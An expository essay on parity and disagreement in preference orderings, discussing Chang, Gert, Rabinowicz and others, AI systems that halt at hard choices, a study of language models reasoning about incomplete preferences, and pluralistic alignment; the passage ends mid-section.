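# Disagreement between people and parity within one evaluator in AI objectives

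## What a set of rankings can record

A preference ordering ranks options from most to least preferred. AI developers use these orderings, or the pairwise comparisons that make them up, to build the objectives that their systems pursue. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores new outputs. These scores then serve as the training objective.

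The orderings that go into an objective often conflict. Sometimes the cause is interpersonal disagreement, where different people hold opposed preferences about the same options. But a single evaluator may also find that she could rank two options either way without making a mistake. Some philosophers describe such options as "on a par" and call the relation parity. The orderings alone do not show which situation produced them, and a method that suits a dispute between people, such as a vote or a compromise, may not suit parity.

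An ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. A profile lists one ordering per person, so identical orderings from two people count as two. A permissible set contains the orderings that one evaluator could hold without making a mistake, and it doesn't record who holds each ordering or how many people do.

### One pair of orderings, two readings

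Take three holidays, adapted from an example in Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*. Let x be a trip to Australia, x+ the same trip with a bonus of $100, and y a trip to South Africa. Here are two orderings of them:

P1: x+ > x > y

P2: y > x+ > x

The intersection of a set of orderings is the partial ordering that ranks one option above another only if every ordering in the set does. Both P1 and P2 put x+ (Australia with $100) above x (Australia without it), so the intersection does too. It leaves x+ and y unranked because P1 puts x+ above y and P2 puts y above x+. It also leaves x and y unranked, since P1 and P2 disagree about that pair in the same way.

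The intersection of P1 and P2 is calculated the same way whether the rankings come from two people or one, but it records different things. If P1 is a woman's ranking and P2 is her brother's, the pair {P1, P2} is a profile, and the intersection records what the two agree on. If the brother is not involved and the woman could reasonably hold either ranking, the pair is a permissible set, and the intersection records what she would be wrong to deny.

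Philosophers commonly use the small-improvement test to probe a gap like the one between x and y. They improve one of the two options slightly. If the improved version still does not beat the other option, the original two were not equally good, because anything better than x would also have to be better than whatever is exactly as good as x. In the example, x+ beats x but does not beat y, so x and y are not tied. This is true both of the siblings' shared ranking of Australia and South Africa and of the woman's own ranking. An analyst who sees only the outcome of the test can tell that the gap is not a tie, but not whether the ranking comes from one person or two.

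Testing each sibling separately would help a little. The sister would pick Australia with or without the bonus, and the brother would pick South Africa both times, so neither would show a gap. But this requires knowing whose answer is whose, which the intersection discards. Even a firm answer from the sister wouldn't settle everything, since she may prefer Australia and also think that preferring South Africa would have been reasonable. The intersection also discards how many people hold each ranking, so it would be the same if ten people held P1 and one held P2.

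### Chang's case for parity

The idea of parity comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has since used it in a proposal for the design of AI. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, but neither seems to have been more creative overall. The comparison needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, here creativity, because asking whether Mozart was better than Michelangelo makes no sense without saying at what.

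She argues against what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the assumption that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. In her view, some pairs that stand in none of these three relations are still comparable, so there must be a fourth way of being comparable.

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Chang credits its introduction to Ronald de Sousa, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces a version about preferences back to the 1950s. In Chang's example, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and neither is better as a career. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one, so the two were not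 equally good to begin with. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Om värderelationer*, applies the same argument to Mozart and Michelangelo. He imagines a "Mozart+" who lived a little longer and wrote one more requiem, or perhaps a few more operas. If Mozart was not a better artist than Michelangelo, Mozart+ would not be better either.

Chang disagrees with the many philosophers who would conclude at this point that the two artists are incomparable. In her second argument, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, an invented sculptor of very little ability. Each sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is plainly comparable with Talentlessi, since he was far more creative. Chang argues that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She applies this to each step back up the line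 and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

This chain is the weaker part of her case. It resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so no one is ever bald. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the assumption about small changes may beg the question against incomparability. For distinguishing one evaluator from several, however, the chain matters much less than the first half of the argument and an account of what the missing relation is.

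### Parity as permissible preference

The philosopher Joshua Gert offered such an account in 2004. He drew on a long tradition in which calling one thing better than another means that one ought to prefer it. To this he added preferences that are rationally permitted but not required. If preferring x to y is required, x is better. If indifference is required, the two are equally good. If preferring x and preferring y are both permitted, x and y may be on a par.

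Chang does not accept this analysis of value in terms of preference. She thinks parity shows that a person choosing between x and y can have an attitude other than preferring x, preferring y or being indifferent. Gert's account needs only the distinction between "must" and "may", without a new attitude. It is also much easier to connect with data about preferences, and the definition of parity at the start follows it.

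Gert explained parity by describing two people "in the same epistemic situation", with the same precise standards and the same interest in the value at issue, who make different but equally rational choices. The two people serve only to show that either preference is permissible, though a quick reader could mistake parity for a kind of disagreement. A single person who chooses Australia, and could have chosen South Africa without error, would show the same thing. Preferring South Africa would be permissible even if nobody preferred it.

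#### The interval model and its failure

To make the account formal, Gert gave each item a range of permissible preference strengths, from a minimum to a maximum, and assumed that any permissible strength for one item could go with any permissible strength for another. His "Range Rule" then defines betterness:

x is better than y if and only if x_min > y_max.

Suppose the permissible strengths of preference are [10, 40] for x and [5, 30] for y. Because the ranges overlap, a person may prefer x at strength 30 and y at 10, or x at 10 and y at 30, so she may rank either one higher. If the range for y were [5, 9], the weakest permissible preference for x would exceed the strongest for y, and x would be better.

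Rabinowicz showed that this cannot represent a very ordinary set of judgments. Add a fourth trip to the earlier three: y+, South Africa with a $100 bonus. Each trip with the bonus is better than the same trip without it. But $100 is too little to settle the choice of continent, so x+ is not better than y, and y+ is not better than x. The Range Rule now requires that

x+_min > x_max and y+_min > y_max.

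Either x_max or y_max must be at least as large as the other. If x_max is at least y_max, then x+_min exceeds y_max, and the rule ranks Australia with the bonus above South Africa. If y_max is at least x_max, the rule ranks South Africa with the bonus above Australia. In both cases, the model produces a ranking that was supposed to be absent.

But a $100 bonus should shift a range only slightly, say from [10, 30] to [11, 31], leaving a large overlap. Loosening the rule to call an item better whenever both of its bounds are higher would let a traveller permissibly value the plain trip at 25 and the trip with the bonus at 12, and so absurdly prefer the plain trip. The model sets limits for each item separately, so it cannot exclude bad combinations. Chang also objected to the model, and her reply to Gert, *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), contains a proof that an interval representation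 of value is incompatible with parity. In *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* (2015), Gert conceded that his model had serious formal problems and proposed an improved one.

#### Rabinowicz's class K

Rabinowicz's remedy was to judge whole orderings instead of single strengths. Let K be the class of all permissible preference orderings of the options under comparison. K contains at least one ordering, and the orderings in it may be partial. He then defines the relations as follows:

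- x is better than y if every ordering in K ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every ordering in K ties them.
- x and y are on a par if some ordering in K ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every ordering in K has a gap between them.

A set of rankings can represent the four trips without difficulty. Let K contain x+ > x > y+ > y and y+ > y > x+ > x. Both orderings rank each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it, so the trip with the bonus is better. They rank the continents in opposite orders, so every Australian trip is on a par with every South African one. Deleting y+ from both orderings leaves P1 and P2.

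In Rabinowicz's model, a gap in an ordering is different from a tie. Someone who is indifferent has weighed the reasons, found them equal, and can take either option without trouble. Someone with a gap has not resolved the conflict between her reasons, and it stays unresolved even if she has to choose. Rabinowicz also leaves open whether K must contain a tie between x and y whenever it contains both strict rankings. David Braddon-Mitchell gave him a counterexample in which one may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but indifference between the two seems irrational. So when preferences are collected, a person who faces options on a par will not necessarily report a tie.

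Pairwise relations also leave out part of what K contains. Rabinowicz gives two classes over three options:

K: x > y > z; x > z > y; z > y > x

K′: y > x > z; y > z > x; z > x > y

Every pair of options is on a par in both classes, but y never ranks first in K and x never ranks first in K′. If each class were the rankings of three voters, x would beat each rival by two votes to one in K, and y would do so in K′. A report that "everything is on a par" is the same for both classes, even though the elections would have different winners.

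One objection is that the sister cannot consistently regard the reasons for Australia as stronger if she thinks that Australia is no better than South Africa. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels*, answers that parity tends to arise where options differ along several dimensions and more than one way of weighting the dimensions is justifiable. The sister can give wildlife a large weight and city life a small one, prefer Australia on that basis, and recognise that the opposite weights would have been just as defensible. Other objections led Rabinowicz to change what "preference" means. The earlier paper had treated a preference as a disposition to choose, but the 2011 article and its journal version, *Value relations revisited* (Rabinowicz, 2012), treat it as a difference in how strongly a person favours each of two items. The class K and the definitions stay the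 same.

#### Sen's orderings

The economist Amartya Sen had used the intersection of several orderings since at least 1973, so the idea was not new in 2008. As Rabinowicz describes Sen's approach, each ordering is an evaluation that reflects a different value commitment or a different aspect of the things compared, and the intersection gives what is definitely better. In Rabinowicz's approach, the orderings are permissible preferences, and one thing is better than another if all of them rank it higher. Sen's approach allows gaps only in the resulting ordering. Rabinowicz also allows them in the underlying orderings, because otherwise he could not distinguish parity from incomparability.

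A ranking of cars by speed and a ranking by comfort can both be correct, because they compare the cars in different respects. But under the intersection of these rankings, one car is better overall only if it is better in every respect, so a large gain in comfort cannot outweigh a tiny loss of speed. If each ranking is instead a verdict on which car is better overall, two opposed verdicts cannot both be correct, and it is hard to see how both could be legitimate when the cars are on a par. Rabinowicz raises this objection against a model of Chang's that resembles Sen's. The objection does not apply to opposed preferences, because neither preference is a claim that one car is better.

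### Agreement and disagreement, with and without parity

Whether people disagree depends on the preferences they actually hold, while whether options are on a par depends on the preferences people could hold without error. Disagreement and parity can each occur with or without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | The options are on a par | The options are not on a par |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Both siblings prefer Australia, though either could permissibly prefer South Africa. | Both siblings prefer Australia with $100 to Australia without it. |
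| **People disagree** | The sister prefers Australia and her brother South Africa, and neither is making a mistake. | One sibling thinks Mozart more creative than Talentlessi; the other thinks the reverse, and is mistaken. |

Agreement about options on a par is the easiest combination to miss, because a survey would show a unanimous result that seems to need no explanation. If a thousand travellers all choose Australia over South Africa, their agreement does not make South Africa the worse trip, since they may have followed the same fashion or used the same travel agent.

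People can also agree that neither option is better. Chang describes an appointments committee that must judge which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown the greater talent in her writings so far. The members read everything, argue about it, consult opinion from around the world, and agree that neither has shown more than the other. They might still prefer different candidates, if a person can permissibly prefer one option while judging the two to be on a par, as Rabinowicz holds.

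The dispute over Talentlessi, in the opposite corner of the table, shows why disagreement is poor evidence of parity. The profile includes both Mozart above Talentlessi and Talentlessi above Mozart, so its intersection leaves the pair unranked, as it does with the two trips. But every ordering in the permissible set puts Mozart above Talentlessi. Anyone who treated every opinion in the profile as permissible would therefore count a mistake as a reasonable alternative.

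The table assumes, often falsely, that the same orderings are permissible for everybody. In another of Chang's examples, a person asks whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better *to her*. Suppose that coffee plainly tastes better to the sister and tea to the brother. Their preferences are opposed and neither is mistaken, but the drinks are not on a par for either of them, because each would be mistaken about his or her own taste in preferring the other cup. So the absence of a mistake does not establish parity. We have to ask whether the *same* person could have held the opposite preference without being mistaken, and a careful notation would therefore give each person i a separate class of permissible orderings, K_i.

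Commitments can produce similar differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz considers an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. In Raz's view, someone who regards companionship and money as exchangeable does not act against reason, but has chosen a life that excludes a certain kind of companionship. Chang has objected that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She holds that when the reasons a person is given leave two options on a par, the person can create a further reason by committing to one of them. Two people who began with the same permissible set might therefore have different reasons after making different commitments.

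### Whether apparent parity is something else

Not everyone accepts that parity exists, and a common rival explanation is vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and the comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo may be one of them. The best-known argument for this view is the philosopher John Broome's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out with Raz's example of a musical and a legal career. The musical career is compared with versions of the legal career that range from much worse to much better. Somewhere in the middle is a zone of legal careers that are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the musical one. If the zone is wider than a single point, it may be false throughout the zone that either career is better, as parity requires, or it may be neither true nor false, which is vagueness.

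Broome rules out a zone of falsehood with what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. If "better" is vague, the upper edge of the zone is blurred and contains a borderline legal career, one that is neither definitely better than the musical career nor definitely not better. In a zone of falsehood, it would also be false that the musical career is better than this legal career. The principle then implies that the legal career is better, which contradicts its being a borderline case. A zone of falsehood would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which it cannot have if "better" is vague.

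Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples. Others defend the principle or versions of it, but according to the encyclopedia, the counterexamples make Broome's argument less convincing. Later defenders of the vagueness view argue instead that we already believe in vagueness, so if it accounts for the hard cases, we don't need an extra relation.

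Rabinowicz replies to a related suspicion, that the orderings in K are just different ways of sharpening a vague ranking. On the usual theory of vagueness, if some sharpenings put x above y and others put y above x, it is neither true nor false that x is better. On his account, the same pattern in K makes it definitely false that x is better and definitely true that the two are on a par. Calling two items on a par is therefore different from calling their ranking vague, though this does not show that any actual pair is on a par. In other work, Rabinowicz allows for both parity and vagueness at once.

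The other common explanation is that one artist was more creative, or they were exactly equal, and we don't know which. Chang attributes this view to Donald Regan, among others, and gives several replies. A person comparing coffee and tea seems to know everything relevant to which tastes better to her, yet she may still judge that neither does. A sceptic can accept this and claim ignorance only about careers and composers. Chang responds with the committee that compared Aye and Bea. She says its members are not uncertain but have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, and that the sceptic must explain why careful people make this error so regularly. This reply has some force, although a careful committee could presumably conclude that neither candidate is better when one is slightly better.

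Chang also has a version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's judgment of actual careers, so it avoids doubts about those judgments. It assumes that adding one dollar can never turn a career from worse than another into better than it. If a legal career starts out so badly paid that it is worse than the philosopher's, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better, then at some salary it must be neither. If the two careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn it from worse to better, which the assumption rules out. The careers are therefore not equal at that salary. But this version resembles the puzzle of the bald man, and it is only as strong as Chang's case that vagueness plays no part in it.

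A more general challenge comes from *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), which defends a principle called Comparability. According to this principle, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x, and the same holds for "taller", "sillier" and every other genuine comparative, leaving aside things to which the comparative does not apply at all. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl count Chang as an opponent, even though she calls items on a par comparable, because on her view neither item is at least as good as the other. In a companion paper, they note that work on the semantics of comparatives widely assumes Comparability, while many philosophers reject it. The principle is compatible with either of the explanations above, since the ranking it guarantees might be unknown, or it might be vague which ranking holds.

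One set of their arguments starts from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. This principle threatens parity. Suppose that x+ is a good holiday, x falls just short of being good, and y is supposedly on a par with both. If y is good, the principle makes y better than x. If y is not good, the principle makes x+ better than y. Either way, y is not on a par with both.

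*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers the arguments that depend on this principle. A defender of parity could start from a weaker principle, which Dorr and colleagues also accept, that anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. This implies that a holiday that is not good is not at least as good as one that is. Concluding that the good holiday is better requires Comparability, so anyone who doubts Comparability has a reason to doubt Strong Monotonicity too, unless particular examples make it compelling in its own right.

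Even if Comparability were true, it would not fully rule out parity in Gert's sense. Comparability is a claim about what is better, and it bears on permissible preference only if one must always prefer the better option. Some philosophers deny that one must. In Michael Slote's example, a hotel manager gives a poor family a room that is good enough, though he considers the presidential suite better. Rabinowicz replies that the suite is better as accommodation and the ordinary room is no worse as shelter, so the manager never prefers what is worse in the relevant respect. That seems right about the hotel, but it is less clear that the same reply works for every such case, and Rabinowicz himself calls his remarks sketchy.

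But suppose the critics are right and there is no parity of any kind. The woman who cannot rank Australia and South Africa then has either a vague ranking or an unknown one, and in both cases no one else is entitled to a say in the answer. If her ranking is vague, P1 and P2 are two ways of making it precise, and she may settle the matter by stipulation. If it is unknown, P1 and P2 are two guesses about one ranking, and she needs more information about the trips or about herself.

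Her quarrel with her brother is different. Suppose her ranking is P1 and his is P2, and both are complete, precise and known to everyone. They still want to go to different continents. If her brother cancels his holiday, the quarrel ends, but any gap in her own ranking remains. If a third sibling who also holds P1 joins them, Australia has two votes to one, whereas a second guess that matches the first does not outvote anything. Other people's opinions may help her find out which trip is better, but then they serve as evidence, and one sibling who has been to both countries could outweigh the other two. If she books Australia for both of them, she overrides a preference that her brother actually holds, which she doesn't do if she books it only for herself.

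## Hard choices: from one chooser to many stakeholders

Chang calls a choice between options that are on a par a "hard choice", and she wants AI systems to treat hard choices differently from all others. Her main examples involve one person, such as someone choosing between two careers. Other writers have applied the idea to groups whose members want different things, which changes what parts of it mean.

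### A machine that stops and asks

In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) argued that developers build AI systems on mistaken assumptions about human values. They treat values as quantities on a common scale. They assume that one option is better than the other unless the two are equally good, in which case a machine may as well toss a coin. They also assume that a person's values already exist for a machine to find, whereas Chang argued that people partly create their values by choosing. She preferred to redesign AI to allow for parity and self-created values. Failing that, she would use AI as a kind of advanced calculator and not let it make decisions for people.

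By 2024 Chang had a more specific plan. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that machines will go on making choices for people and proposes that developers design them to recognise hard choices. A machine that reaches one should "halt its processing and await human input", a proposal that Wang (2025) quotes and criticises in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she calls recognising hard cases "a necessary fix" for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.

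People already supervise machines in other ways. A soldier may be able to abort an autonomous weapon's attack, and a learning system that is uncertain about its goal may observe people to learn what they want. The learning system is meant to find an answer that its user already has. In a hard choice, on Chang's view, the user has no answer yet and must create a reason by committing to one of the options. Chang holds that people have this power as rational agents and that machines, however sophisticated, do not.

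The proposal also rests on Chang's claim that when options are on a par, the relation between them rules out an arbitrary pick, such as a coin toss. She thinks the relation does not rule this out when someone is uncertain, cannot compare the options at all, or is applying a vague concept. Without this claim, the machine could toss the coin itself and would not need to stop. Wang rejects the claim for small choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Wang seems right about holidays, but the case for stopping is stronger when the choice will shape someone's life.

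Suppose a hospital has a triage tool that directs patients to treatment. A patient with a painful but not urgent condition could have an operation, which would bring more relief, or take drugs, which would disrupt her life less. She knows the likely results of both and could reasonably prefer either. The tool stops and asks her to choose. She decides that getting back to running matters enough to put up with a hard recovery, and on Chang's account this commitment gives her a reason for the operation that she did not have before. She is also the one who will go through the recovery, and nobody else has to accept her reason.

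Chang's examples go well beyond patients like this one. In the 2021 essay she includes government policies among the things that may be on a par, and the later chapter opens with machines that might help governments set taxes, distribute healthcare resources and manage deep political disagreements. A minister could find two tax policies on a par, but citizens who disagree about tax may each have a firm preference.

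### Stakeholders in place of a chooser

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) note that Chang developed parity for "an individual agent or authority" and reinterpret it for a setting with different stakeholders, by which they mean anyone with a part or an interest in an AI system. They regard hard choices in AI development as inherently political because stakeholders differ in their interests, their power and how they judge a proposal.

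Dobbe and colleagues argue that a system's stakeholders may have no agreed standard for it to learn, whereas much work on alignment assumes that people's preferences already exist and that a machine can learn them from behaviour. They ask developers to set up channels for dissent, which they define as feedback that falls outside earlier inputs and challenges the basis of the current consensus. Here they follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees dissent as a way to keep decisions deliberative rather than imposed.

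Dobbe and colleagues also describe where in development the conflicts tend to arise. When developers formulate the problem, they have to include enough people for the result to be legitimate and still arrive at workable requirements. When they choose what the model will represent, they may leave out something that people want to argue about. For example, the nurses using the triage tool might object that it has no input for whether a patient has anyone at home to look after her. During testing, a system can meet its specification and still work badly on a real ward. Once it is in use, people need a way to leave it ("exit") or change it ("voice"). If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building the system. They add that because a few technology companies control much of AI development, developers' good intentions won't be enough without democratic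 oversight.

In their glossary, Dobbe and colleagues define a commitment as a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system is meant to operate. This is useful because stakeholders can hold the developers to it. But it gives the developers a reason to keep their word, whereas Chang's commitment gives a person a reason to prefer one of her own options. A patient who objected to the tool's design gains no reason to prefer that design when its developers promise to keep it. Dobbe and colleagues say that developers should not choose on stakeholders' behalf. Still, if the deliberation ends without agreement and the hospital installs the tool anyway, one party has decided for the others.

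They also want dissent to help "surface parity" between design options. Dissent can draw attention to an option that the developers overlooked, but it is not a test for parity, because people can disagree when one option is plainly better and agree when two are on a par.

Their discussion of vagueness also shifts from one person to many. One view they consider ties a concept's meaning to how far a community agrees on it, and they imagine Persians, Romans and Greek cities drawing the line between a heap and a non-heap in different places. In the debate over Mozart and Michelangelo, however, "more creative" was supposed to have borderline cases even for a single careful speaker.

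### The same tool with an administrator

Now suppose the hospital uses its triage tool to allocate its one free intensive care bed. One patient is sicker, but another would benefit more. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* raises a dilemma of this kind and doubts that it always has an objectively correct answer. According to the article, whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, not on whether the decision is personal or impersonal. That may be a good guide to when a machine should stop, but whom it should ask depends very much on whether the decision is personal.

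The tool stops and asks an administrator. She is well informed, regards both ways of allocating the bed as permissible, and commits to treating the sickest first. Her commitment may give her a reason to follow the same rule tomorrow, but it gives the man who loses the bed no reason to change his preference, which was clear all along. He can ask what entitles her to decide, and whether anyone will hear his side. Those questions would make no sense if put to the woman who chose an operation for herself.

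If the administrator had already thought that treating the sickest first was clearly better, while her doctors were split, she would have faced no hard choice. A tool that treated the doctors' split as parity would still stop and ask her, and she would give the answer she already had. The tool's records would wrongly show that she had settled a hard choice, when her answer had decided a dispute in favor of one side.

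### Whether a machine can detect parity

A machine must detect parity before it can stop there. Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that current AI agents cannot do this and calls the failure the Identification Problem. Wang defines a choice as hard when neither option is better than or preferred to the other but the two are not equal, as the small-improvement test can show. This definition is broader than Chang's parity because it includes choices that Wang thinks it is fine to settle by tossing a coin.

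Wang separates hard choices from disagreement with a thought experiment in which all experts in ethics agree, with complete certainty, on the values an AI system should serve. They also agree that no single set of precise weights for those values is the correct one. Some choices are still hard even though the experts have nothing to dispute, and a system that uses one set of weights will be misaligned with their unanimous view. This case would be hard to identify with Dobbe and colleagues' framework, because no one dissents.

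According to Wang, the problem is that developers design AI agents as optimisers. An agent with several objectives commonly adds them up into one weighted score. Given any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal, so this method cannot represent any relation other than better, worse or equal. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. But this does not pick out the hard choices either. It would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better on some objective, although nobody finds that choice hard. It would also keep two baskets of fruit between which a shopper is exactly indifferent.

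Wang's suggested repair is to give the agent several scoring models, each with a slightly different but permissible set of weights, and to let it act only when they all agree. Here is how this might work for the patient choosing between an operation and drugs, with invented scores out of ten:

| Option | Relief | Ease | Score, weights 60/40 | Score, weights 40/60 | Score, weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
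| Operation | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Drugs | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Drugs, slightly easier | 5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Drugs, much easier | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

A tool that only used equal weights would rate the operation and the original drugs equally, and would switch to the drugs as soon as they became slightly easier. A tool that used the 60/40 and 40/60 models together would stop both before and after that slight improvement, because the two models would rank the options differently. If the drugs became much easier, both models would rank them higher and the tool could go ahead, as the test requires. Wang does not claim to have shown that the method is practical. Someone also has to decide which weights are permissible, and with a wide enough range the tool would stop almost every time.

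The idea comes from a model by Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings in one person's mind to the members of a jury. They say the model could represent conflict between people or within one person. That flexibility is a problem for a tool that must identify whom to consult. If its designers chose the two sets of weights as limits on what this patient could reasonably hold, a conflict between the models indicates parity. If they estimated one set from younger patients and the other from older patients, the same conflict indicates disagreement between the groups, and this patient may not find the choice hard. The scores are the same either way, so the designers would have to record where each set of weights came from.

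Wang objects that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means and passes over large language models, which can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang adds that Chang does not explain why machines must recognise hard choices when people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot. These are fair requests for detail. Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which no existing AI responds to. This objection seems weaker, because in Chang's proposal the human responds to reasons and the machine only has to detect when to hand the choice over.

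The practical objection is that a person often cannot step in. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and probably dangerous, and an intensive care bed may have to be assigned before a meeting can be held. Chang leaves some room for a coin toss in such cases, because her ban on coin tosses concerns only how the options compare, and she counts saving time as a separate kind of consideration.

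### Who can settle the choice

Even an agent that identified hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. An agent resolves a hard choice, in Wang's sense, when it goes from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. Tossing a coin or switching off all but one scoring model would select an option, but the agent would still have no preference of its own. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote. Wang takes it as fact, without claiming to prove it, that no known technology lets an agent revise its objectives as freely as a person does.

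Wang is also unsure that anyone should build such an agent, because it might adopt goals that conflict with human ones, and because people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves. But picking at random disconnects what an agent does from its internal state. Wang argues that if people ever wanted to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, the agent would have to resolve the choice itself, but acknowledges that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable in this way.

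Laitinen and Sahlgren had already argued in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that robots cannot settle hard choices in the way Chang proposes. They describe a commitment as the exercise of a "normative power", like making a promise or signing a contract. In their view, a robot may do one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise, and its choice creates no reason that anyone should respect.

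They do not think the robot's designers can simply commit on its behalf. If the designers program a robot always to choose P over R, the robot no longer treats that choice as hard, but it may then face a new hard choice between P and R+, a slightly improved R. Designers may also lack the standing to commit. No one can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place, and someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the voters but does not exercise their power to decide. Similarly, a hospital that programs "sickest first" into its tool ensures that result but may not have had the authority to choose it.

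The users of a robot are better placed, but only if they make the particular choice themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren mention a delivery robot that stops and phones its user for a decision. This is a small-scale version of Chang's proposal, and they accept that it could work, though it would make the robot less autonomous. They add that other people affected by a robot should perhaps have a say "in general, and not only in the puzzle cases". If so, their claim to be heard does not depend on parity. The man who wanted the intensive care bed would have that claim even if the administrator found her decision easy.

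A group can still make commitments. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare making a personal commitment with making a binding decision in a meeting whose members have the right authority. An ethics committee that patients and staff had empowered to set the admission rule could perhaps commit the hospital in this way. But unlike the woman choosing her own treatment, the committee would need to get its authority from a procedure that the people affected had reason to accept.

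### Language models and unstated preferences

Noticing that a set of stated preferences does not answer a question is a simpler ability than detecting parity. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B for this simpler ability. They gave the models rankings, mostly of 50 items or more, and asked each type of question 30 times per model. The rankings determined the answers to some questions but not others. When the rankings did not determine an answer, the researchers counted a response as correct only if the model indicated this.

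All four models did much worse on the questions without answers, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero. The clearest results came from comparisons between bundles of items. Suppose a user ranks four items A > B > C > D, and the question is whether she prefers A and D together or B and C together. A ranks above both B and C, but D ranks below both, so the ranking does not settle the question. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, here A and D, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. Their responses rarely mentioned that this was an assumption, and giving credit to those that did hardly changed the gap in accuracy.

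In a different task, the models received a list of comparisons and had to work out whether these implied that one item beat another. When the list implied no answer, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to give one anyway or reject the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a chain of comparisons did connect them. They scored well on the questions without answers partly because they declared items incomparable too readily.

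When the researchers offered "not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer, the models chose it more often. On the list-of-comparisons task, this helped Gemini-2.5-Pro but led Claude-4.5-Sonnet to choose that answer even when the question could be settled. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably help either. Letting them write and run code removed the errors caused by long inputs, but on bundle comparisons and ranking questions without answers the models were wrong every time, because they built their assumptions into the programs.

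Developers had released newer models by the time the study appeared in August 2026, so current error rates may differ. The study also concerns missing information, which is not the same as parity. A user who has not compared two bundles may have a firm preference that she never stated. Passing every test would show that a model can tell when the record lacks this information, but the model would still need a way to find out why it is missing.

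Errors on bundles are the more serious kind for a machine that is supposed to stop at parity. If the triage tool relied on such a model and the patient's record did not say how she weighed relief against disruption, the tool might apply a rule of its own and send her for the operation without asking her. She would have no sign that it had skipped a question. Errors in the other direction would at least be visible, since the tool would keep asking her about choices she had already settled.

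The same habit could mislead an administrator who asks how many patients prefer one admission rule to another. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a model which confidently combines incomplete preferences can produce a consensus that is not in the data. If the model's output was that most patients favour treating the sickest first, the administrator might see no need to consult them, even though many had never compared the two rules.

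## Pluralistic alignment: reasonable answers and population shares

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment want language models to represent differing opinions instead of averaging them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the programme and proposes three targets. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

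Researchers have since asked survey participants how long a couple should be in a relationship before getting married. Suppose 60% of a country's adults would say at least two years, 30% would say one year, and 10% would say the length of time doesn't matter.

| Target | What the model does with the question | The set of answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Overton** | Explains all three answers in one response, if all three are reasonable | A profile or a permissible set, depending on what "reasonable" means |
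| **Steerable** | Answers as someone who puts family approval first, when told to | Either, depending on which perspectives the developers offer |
| **Distributional** | Says "at least two years" in about 60 conversations out of 100 | A profile, without the names |

### Shares and perspectives

The distributional target needs a profile because its shares come from counting people and can't be derived from a permissible set. For example, the fact that a woman could reasonably wait either one year or two doesn't make either answer 60% likely.

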